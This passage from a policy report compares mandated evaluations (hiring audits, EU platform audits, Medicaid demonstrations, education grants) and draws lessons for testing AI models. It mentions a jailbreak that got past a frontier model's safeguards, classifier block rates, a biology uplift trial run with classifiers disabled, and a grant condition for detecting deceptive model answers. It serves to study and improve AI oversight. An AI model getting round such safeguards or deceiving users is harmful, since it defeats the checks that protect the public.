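The platforms may have fixed problems that the first auditors found. But the figures would also improve if platforms or auditors adopted easier tests, and they don't show how serious the remaining failures are. KPMG adds that the Commission's investigations still limited the overall conclusions. An auditor may reasonably hesitate to declare a platform compliant while the Commission is considering the same question, but this could leave the audits least conclusive on the matters that worry the Commission most.

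The DSA Observatory, a research project that wants later audits to be better, still found some of the disclosures useful, including the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance. These matter because much of the Act is in general terms. A platform that has to deal with reports of illegal content in a timely way might define "timely" as within seven days. If it handles 95% of reports in that time, its auditor may well give a positive opinion, but the same platform might fail with a benchmark of 24 hours. Readers who can see the benchmark can at least object to it, but they will find it hard to compare platforms that chose different benchmarks.

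One of the European Commission's aims was for the published reports to offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024) describes the first documents as lengthy and often unwieldy. The second report from the social media company X (2025) runs to 86 pages. Some of that length is worthwhile, since the report lists the specific tests the auditor performed, with their timing and results.

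The European Commission also expected the audits to inform its supervision of the platforms. It can investigate and fine the platforms itself, so a critical audit could have serious consequences. The opinion counts don't show whether any audit has had such consequences, and the Commission might have opened the same investigations without the audits.

### Medicaid demonstrations

Medicaid is a health insurance programme that the US federal government and the states run for people with low incomes. The federal government can waive some Medicaid rules to let a state try a new approach, called a demonstration. Demonstrations cost the federal government $109 billion in the 2015 financial year, about a third of its Medicaid spending, according to *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

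In return for the waiver, a state must evaluate its demonstration. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, negotiates the exact terms with each state. Many states could do the evaluation themselves until CMS began to tighten those terms in 2014.

GAO examined eight states, which accounted for about 47% of demonstration spending, but didn't count evaluations nationally. Many of the evaluations it found were weak. In four of the eight states, a contractor that reviewed evaluations for CMS had concerns about the lack of comparison groups, or about the groups used, to estimate what would have happened without the demonstration.

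Other evaluations left out the most important question. Massachusetts could pay seven hospitals up to $690 million to improve care and reduce costs. Five years later, the state's report described the hospitals' projects but had no data on whether the payments had achieved anything, so it was monitoring rather than evaluation. Arkansas used Medicaid money to buy private insurance for more than 200,000 people, partly to reduce gaps in coverage when their incomes changed, but its evaluation had no data on those gaps.

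The results were also late, mainly because of how CMS set the deadlines. It usually required a final report after a demonstration expired, but states kept renewing their demonstrations, and each renewal postponed the report. This happened in all seven states that had completed a cycle of three to five years. Maryland's new deadline was June 2023, seven years after its interim report. CMS therefore decided on renewals using interim reports, which generally covered only the early years.

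CMS officials told GAO that the states' evaluations had generally not been very informative for policy decisions. But early data on incentive payments to hospitals helped CMS think about redesigning those schemes, and officials in one state said its interim results were a significant part of negotiations in 2016. Some state officials blamed the weak evaluations on a shortage of money and staff. Yet New York's evaluation of its incentive payments cost only $3.9 million, or 0.03% of the $12.8 billion the state could spend on the payments.

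CMS had similar difficulties with the evaluations it ran itself. It wanted to study states that delivered long-term care through managed care companies, but data problems reduced the number it could examine from 20 to two. It also had no policy on when to publish its findings.

Some of this has changed. By the time of GAO's report, the latest terms for all seven states required an independent evaluator. CMS now requires a final report after each approval period, even if the state renews, and in 2020 it adopted a policy for publishing its own evaluations after a review lasting at least 16 weeks. GAO had recommended both changes and counts them as implemented. GAO also asked CMS to define when a state may do a less rigorous evaluation. In February 2025, seven years after the report, CMS said it needed more experience before it could write general guidance. The new rules should produce earlier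 reports, but those reports may still lack a comparison group.

### Education grants tied to evidence

The Investing in Innovation Fund, known as i3, is closer to AI safety grantmaking than the other three. Between 2010 and 2016, the US Department of Education used it to make 172 grants worth $1.4 billion for new teaching methods and school reforms. Every grantee had to fund an independent evaluation. The size of the grant depended on how much evidence already supported the idea:

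| Type of grant | Purpose | Grants made | Evaluations that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Test new ideas | 115 | 15% |
| Validation | Expand methods that have some evidence, regionally or nationally | 46 | 48% |
| Scale-up | Expand proven methods nationally | 11 | 56% |

Validation and Scale-up grants made up a third of the total but received almost three-quarters of the money.

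*Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 148 evaluations that were ready in time. It judged them by the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, which depend heavily on whether a study compared similar groups of pupils. The standards were met by 112 evaluations (76%), compared with 42% of the other studies the Clearinghouse has rated. The 112 included 37 well-run randomised trials that earned the highest rating.

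Far fewer of the evaluations, 39 (26%), found that the method had worked, with at least one statistically significant benefit for pupils and no significant harm. This is disappointing for the schools, but the evaluation condition didn't fail, because the fund could usually find out which ideas had good evidence behind them.

The Department also helped evaluators meet its standards by spending $25 million, less than 2% of the value of the grants, on experts who advised them on their designs. Half of the evaluators had at least nine calls a year with the experts. Initially, 21 Development grantees proposed designs that could not have met the standards, and 14 produced better ones with this help. All but one of the evaluators registered their designs in advance, which makes it harder to hide a bad result or report only the best of many measures. The Department never tested how much of the improvement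 was due to the experts.

Goodson and colleagues count 94% of the evaluations as independent, meaning only that neither the method's developer nor the grantee's staff who delivered it collected or analysed the outcome data. The grantee still paid the evaluator. About two-thirds of the Scale-up grantees also left a fairly large number of participating schools, teachers or pupils out of the evaluation, often without explanation. If these included the schools where the method had gone badly, the results would look too good.

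The fund let grantees apply for a larger grant if they had a sound evaluation and a positive result. Of the Development and Validation grantees whose methods had worked, 38% received a larger grant from i3 or its successor. Many of the results came too late for i3 to use. The National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance counted only 67 completed evaluations by May 2017, after i3 had stopped making grants. Later evaluations could influence only the successor fund, or the schools and researchers who read them.

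### The four compared

The table applies the six questions about the invented grant to these requirements.

| Question | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | Medicaid demonstrations | i3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the evaluator? | The employer | The platform | The state | The grantee |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The employer | The platform | The state, which could often use its own staff before 2014 | The grantee |
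| What may the evaluator see? | The rules don't specify, and the software's vendor often holds the data | Relevant data and premises | The state's data, which may be incomplete | Outcome data that the grantee's staff didn't collect |
| What standard applies? | A formula with no pass mark | The Act, sometimes through the platform's own benchmarks | Questions that CMS and the state agree | Clearinghouse standards, which were optional for Development grants |
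| Who controls publication? | The employer posts a summary on its own website | The platform must publish the report | CMS must post or link to the state's reports within 30 days | The grantee must make the results widely available |
| What decision follows? | None that depends on the result | The platform responds to recommendations, and the Commission may investigate | Renewal, though the findings have rarely affected it | Eligibility for a larger grant |

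In all four cases, the evaluated party normally hired the evaluator. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this encourages leniency, and i3's evaluators may have been lenient in ways that a review of their methods wouldn't reveal. But most of them produced sound studies, so who hired the evaluator can't explain the difference between i3's record and New York's. A more plausible explanation is that somebody outside i3's projects judged every evaluation against a published standard, whereas an auditor in New York could use random numbers and expect nobody to object.

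Another likely reason is that the Department knew exactly who owed it an evaluation, so researchers could count the 24 missing ones, whereas nobody can count the missing audits in New York. The EU also has a list of the companies it covers. Covered companies should be easier to identify under Illinois's audit law for frontier developers than under Local Law 144, because few companies train frontier models and most are well known.

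Medicaid's experience suggests that an evaluation must be due before the decision it is meant to inform. CMS could require a final evaluation as a condition of approving a demonstration and still renew the demonstration without one, because its terms allowed the report to come after the renewal. AI safety grants could have the same problem if a funder renews a grant before the first final report is due.

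These explanations are only suggestions, because four cases are too few to test them. Six questions with just two possible answers each would give 64 combinations, and this comparison covers four. The table also leaves out that i3's grantees volunteered in return for money, while New York imposed its requirement on employers, who could lose a lawsuit by complying. The quality figures of 76% and 79% are not comparable, because a Clearinghouse rating describes a study's design and a positive opinion under the Digital Services Act describes a platform's conduct.

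None of the four records shows what would have happened without the requirement, either. Some of i3's grantees would probably have arranged good evaluations anyway, and Wright and colleagues say that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination.

The subject being studied may affect the quality of evaluations as much as the rules do. i3's evaluators could use established methods for running trials in schools and widely accepted outcome measures such as test scores and graduation rates. No measure of whether a model deceives its users is nearly as well established, so a funder that applied i3's rules to AI safety research might get a much lower share of sound studies.

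## Which conditions make an evaluation useful for policy

An evaluation is **useful for policy** if some possible result would change a decision, the result arrives in time, and the decision-maker can check it. Even a sound study can be useless to the person who paid for it if it doesn't meet these conditions. An official can check a result by having the test repeated or by asking a second expert to review the records.

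### Usefulness and rigour

Rigour is how well the evidence supports the conclusion, but even a rigorous test can have no effect on what anyone does. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented safeguards, one in ten is faulty, and the stricter test passes 20% of the faulty ones and 95% of the sound ones. Suppose an official can either install a safeguard or replace it for £8 million, and installing a faulty one causes £50 million of damage.

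Without a test, she would install it, because the expected damage is £5 million. With the test, she would install it after a pass and replace it after a failure. Of the 1,000 safeguards, 20 faulty ones pass and 125 safeguards fail, so her average cost is

0.02 × £50 million + 0.125 × £8 million = £2 million

The test saves her £3 million per safeguard. The builders' own test would save only about £350,000.

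Now suppose a faulty safeguard causes £500 million of damage. A safeguard that passes the stricter test still has a 2.3% chance of being faulty, so the expected damage is about £11 million. She will therefore replace it whatever the result, which makes the test worth nothing to her even though it is as rigorous as before.

Even a rough finding can settle a policy choice within days. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon found what the US government called a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In response, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export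 controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The finding was timely and changed a decision, but neither the company nor the public could properly check it. The new decision may also have been a bad one, since Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar ones.

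### Six conditions and their costs

The body that requires an evaluation should state which decision the results will inform and set a threshold before anyone sees them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complains that the companies building AI models also decide what counts as passing, and a company that sets the pass mark after the test can always choose one it has met. Setting the threshold early means officials choose it when they know least, and they may well choose the wrong number. They can therefore allow themselves to depart from it if they publish their reasons. This is still better than having no threshold, because everyone can see that they changed their minds.

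An evaluation also needs a counterfactual. For a dangerous ability, this means comparing what people can do with the model and without it. Anthropic's point about other public models relied on this comparison, since suspending Fable 5 would have prevented few attacks if those models offered the same help. The comparison is expensive because a trial needs a second group of people who don't use the model. It can also mislead. If five developers sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing. A regulator should therefore specify the baseline, and ordinary internet search is usually a better one than rival models.

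Comparable results across developers help an official decide which of several models needs restrictions. Fortune's commentary points out that the public can't know whether companies evaluate risks consistently. In California, a panel of experts recommended in November that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). But a common test soon becomes a target for developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that benchmarks saturate, meaning models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A regulator could require a few common tests, replace their questions often, and let evaluators choose the rest.

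An evaluation's result has to arrive before the decision, which usually means delaying the decision or doing a quicker test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that in June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Some of the best tests take longer than that. The sensible compromise is to do the quick tests before release and set a date to reconsider the decision when the slower ones finish.

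Evaluators should publish unfavourable results, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a lack of published results means that an evaluation found problems or that none took place. Developers may admit fewer evaluators as a result while access is voluntary, but this problem largely disappears once the law requires access. A bill in the New York State Legislature would require large frontier developers to give an outside verifier unredacted versions of the documents they publish, so at least one outsider could see what they had removed.

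Finally, somebody must have a duty to respond to a bad result. Proposals differ greatly on what that response should be. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a survey of them by the advocacy group fathomai, describes one that lets attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic's would let the government block a release, while OpenAI's, the weakest, would give the government an advisory role. Automatic penalties are risky because tests are sometimes wrong. The stricter test in the example fails 45 sound safeguards as well as 80 faulty ones. Such penalties would also give developers more reason to fight every finding. A milder duty would require the developer to fix the problem, dispute it with evidence or publicly accept the risk, all by a deadline. An emergency power could cover urgent cases. California's panel proposed one that would let officials shut down a dangerous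 system if its developer refused to contain it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

### A trial with laboratory novices

AI models do well on written biology questions, which has led to fears that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices in a laboratory.

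The trial included 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could do than what their developers allowed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

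The **primary endpoint**, the outcome researchers choose in advance as their main test, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This null result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

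Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that probably contains the true value, if the statistical model is right). The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers did not plan it in advance, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint would have had if more people had finished.

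Whether the trial could settle a policy question depends on the threshold. Suppose a government had promised to require extra safeguards if AI at least doubled novices' success on a typical task. The trial couldn't have shown whether that threshold was met, because 2 is well inside the interval. If the threshold had been a tripling, the pooled estimate would have been fairly good evidence that these models fell short of it. Hong and colleagues say there is no consensus on how much help is meaningful, so a government would have had to choose the threshold itself.

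The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum represents AI developers, which would generally prefer findings that their models are harmless. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication, so the trial was not fully independent. The researchers had publicly registered their primary endpoint before they began, which made an unwelcome result harder to hide.

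A policymaker can infer from the trial that the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help, and that these models' scores on written tests overstated their usefulness in a laboratory. But she can't infer that the models on sale in late 2026 are equally limited. Most of the trial used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 became available with only about two weeks left, and the paper came out six months after the last session. The trial also didn't cover experts, or novices using AI tools built for biology, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

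The trial took roughly 22,600 hours of participants' time, which makes it hard to repeat with newer models. A government could keep the laboratory, tasks and scoring rules ready, and repeat the trial when a cheaper test suggested that models had improved substantially. The new trial would need easier tasks or more participants, because another trial in which about 6% of participants succeed would leave much the same uncertainty.

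### When the government runs the test

A government institute can get its results to a minister much faster than a university can. This closeness also creates a conflict, because the institute advises people who may already have decided what they want. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department, which also restricted Fable 5.

That case has the clearest link between a test and a decision. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* dates the order to 12 June and its lifting to 30 June. In between, Anthropic built a new classifier, software that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". When the Commerce Department lifted the order, Secretary Howard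 Lutnick said it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. His statement didn't mention CAISI's test, so the connection is a reasonable inference.

Outsiders have little to check CAISI's verdict with. If CAISI also thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic's wording suggests, its verdict can't explain why the government banned one version and approved the other. The exact block rate matters too. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop gives 99.9%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once at a 99% block rate, and about a 10% chance at 99.9%. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests, and a full evaluation would have weighed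 those extra flags against the added protection.

The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 in the same month shows no such link. OpenAI briefed officials on the model's capabilities, and the White House asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* says officials intervened because they expected the model's abilities to be similar to those of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. Lutnick wanted agencies to test and approve GPT-5.6 before a wider release. Neither Business Standard nor The Straits Times reports that a test result led to the restriction, or what result would have ended it. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government choosing the customers.

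Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls the American arrangement ad hoc and says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically. More money would help, and so would requiring the institute to publish its findings separately from the minister's decision. If a minister then released a model that had failed, or restricted one that had passed, the public would at least know he had other reasons.

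### Evidence first, or consequences first

Governments can ask for evidence before they know how they will use all of it. *Trust but Verify (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026)*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends laws that generate evidence for later policy. Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. Under the report's proposal, companies would design their own safety practices but would have to disclose the evidence, and public bodies would have the power to check it.

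California's SB 53 normally requires large developers to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. They must also report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials could use these reports to notice a pattern that no single company would see.

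SB 53 is weak on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies for enforcement on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its evaluators. Carnegie discloses that some of the people who worked on their report have since moved to jobs where its advice matters, including one contributor now at Anthropic, an adviser now at OpenAI, and another contributor at the state office that receives the incident reports.

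The Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil rights in technology, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. One danger is capture, in which evaluators or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to check. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar complaint about proposals that let developers choose and pay their certifiers. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back. California's panel recommended that the state license evaluators and consider assigning their work itself.

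According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT also warns of "regulatory moats", rules so expensive to follow that they keep smaller competitors out. CDT says industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, which could leave out harms to civil rights. It cites New York's hiring audits as an example of a law whose scope was too narrow to change much. But widening the scope to include discrimination leaves an evaluator with a fixed budget less time to test for hacking.

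Carnegie and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) both favor policies that produce evidence. CDT (2025) welcomed "evidence-seeking policy", and a few months later Carnegie's Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, praised SB 53's "evidence-generating" measures. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT paper, differs from Carnegie mainly in her emphasis that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Carnegie's approach depends on legislators using the evidence later, and CDT is concerned that they might not.

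California's governor proposed stronger powers within a year of SB 53 taking effect, but he had convened the panel after widely reported cyberattacks by AI agents. The November recommendations therefore don't show that reports filed under SB 53 changed anyone's mind, and they don't clearly support Carnegie. A legislature could make the approach more reliable by setting a date on which an agency must publish what it has learned and recommend either a new rule or none. Bogen's objection would still apply to dangers that appear before that date, so the emergency power would still be necessary.

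### The detector clause rewritten

The invented grant for a detector of deceptive answers said only that the project "must be evaluated". A full condition might read:

> The Funder will choose an evaluator with no ties to the Team and pay it from a separate budget. The Team will give the evaluator the detector, its code, its training data and the records of earlier versions. The evaluator will test the detector on at least 500 deceptive and 5,000 honest answers that the Team has not seen, from the models of at least three developers. At least a quarter of the deceptive answers will contain no false statement. The detector passes if it catches at least 80% of the deceptive answers, wrongly flags no more than 1% of the honest ones, and catches at least ten percentage points more of the deceptive answers than the best free alternative does with the same rate of false alarms. The evaluator will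 report at least 60 days before the Funder decides whether to offer a second grant of £1 million, and will publish the report within 30 days of finishing it, whatever the result. The Team may point out factual errors. The evaluator may omit details that would help someone evade the detector, if it says that it has done so. Within 30 days of the report, the Team will answer each criticism in writing. The Funder will publish its decision and reasons for the second grant. The result will not affect payment of the first £500,000.

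The terms "choose an evaluator" and "a separate budget" mean that the team neither chooses the evaluator nor pays for the evaluation. If the work costs £40,000, the funder spends an additional 8% on top of a £500,000 grant.

Records of earlier versions let the evaluator see whether the team repeatedly changed the detector to suit its own test questions. They may also show which ideas failed, and that could save another team a year.

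Testing the detector on answers "that the Team has not seen" prevents it from passing by memory, and using models from "at least three developers" makes it harder to pass by recognising one model's style. The funder could run the same test on other detectors it pays for and compare them fairly.

The "no false statement" part of the test shows whether a detector only spots falsehoods. The one-quarter proportion is arbitrary, and the funder should ask likely users what proportion they expect.

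A detector that just passes catches 80% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Among 10,000 ordinary answers of which 1% are deceptive, it would catch 80 and raise 99 false alarms, so about 45% of its flags would be right, compared with 15% for the detector in the original example. The test is large enough to keep the margin of error to about 3.5 percentage points for the detection rate and 0.3 for the false alarm rate, but a detector very close to either threshold could still pass or fail by luck.

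Comparing the detector with "the best free alternative" shows what it adds for a user, who could have had that alternative without the grant. It doesn't show whether the team would have built the detector anyway. The funder could get some evidence on that by recording, when it makes the grant, what other money the team has and what the team would have done if rejected.

The "at least 60 days before" requirement gives the funder time to question the evaluator, and "whatever the result" prevents the team from hiding a failure. The team can correct errors but has no editorial control.

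"With its reasons" means that the funder may still offer the second grant to a team whose detector failed, perhaps because it failed in an interesting way, but must explain that decision.

If the grant terms say that the evaluation "will not affect payment of the first £500,000", a team that fails can lose at most the chance of a second grant. The team therefore has less reason to hide problems but still cares about the result.
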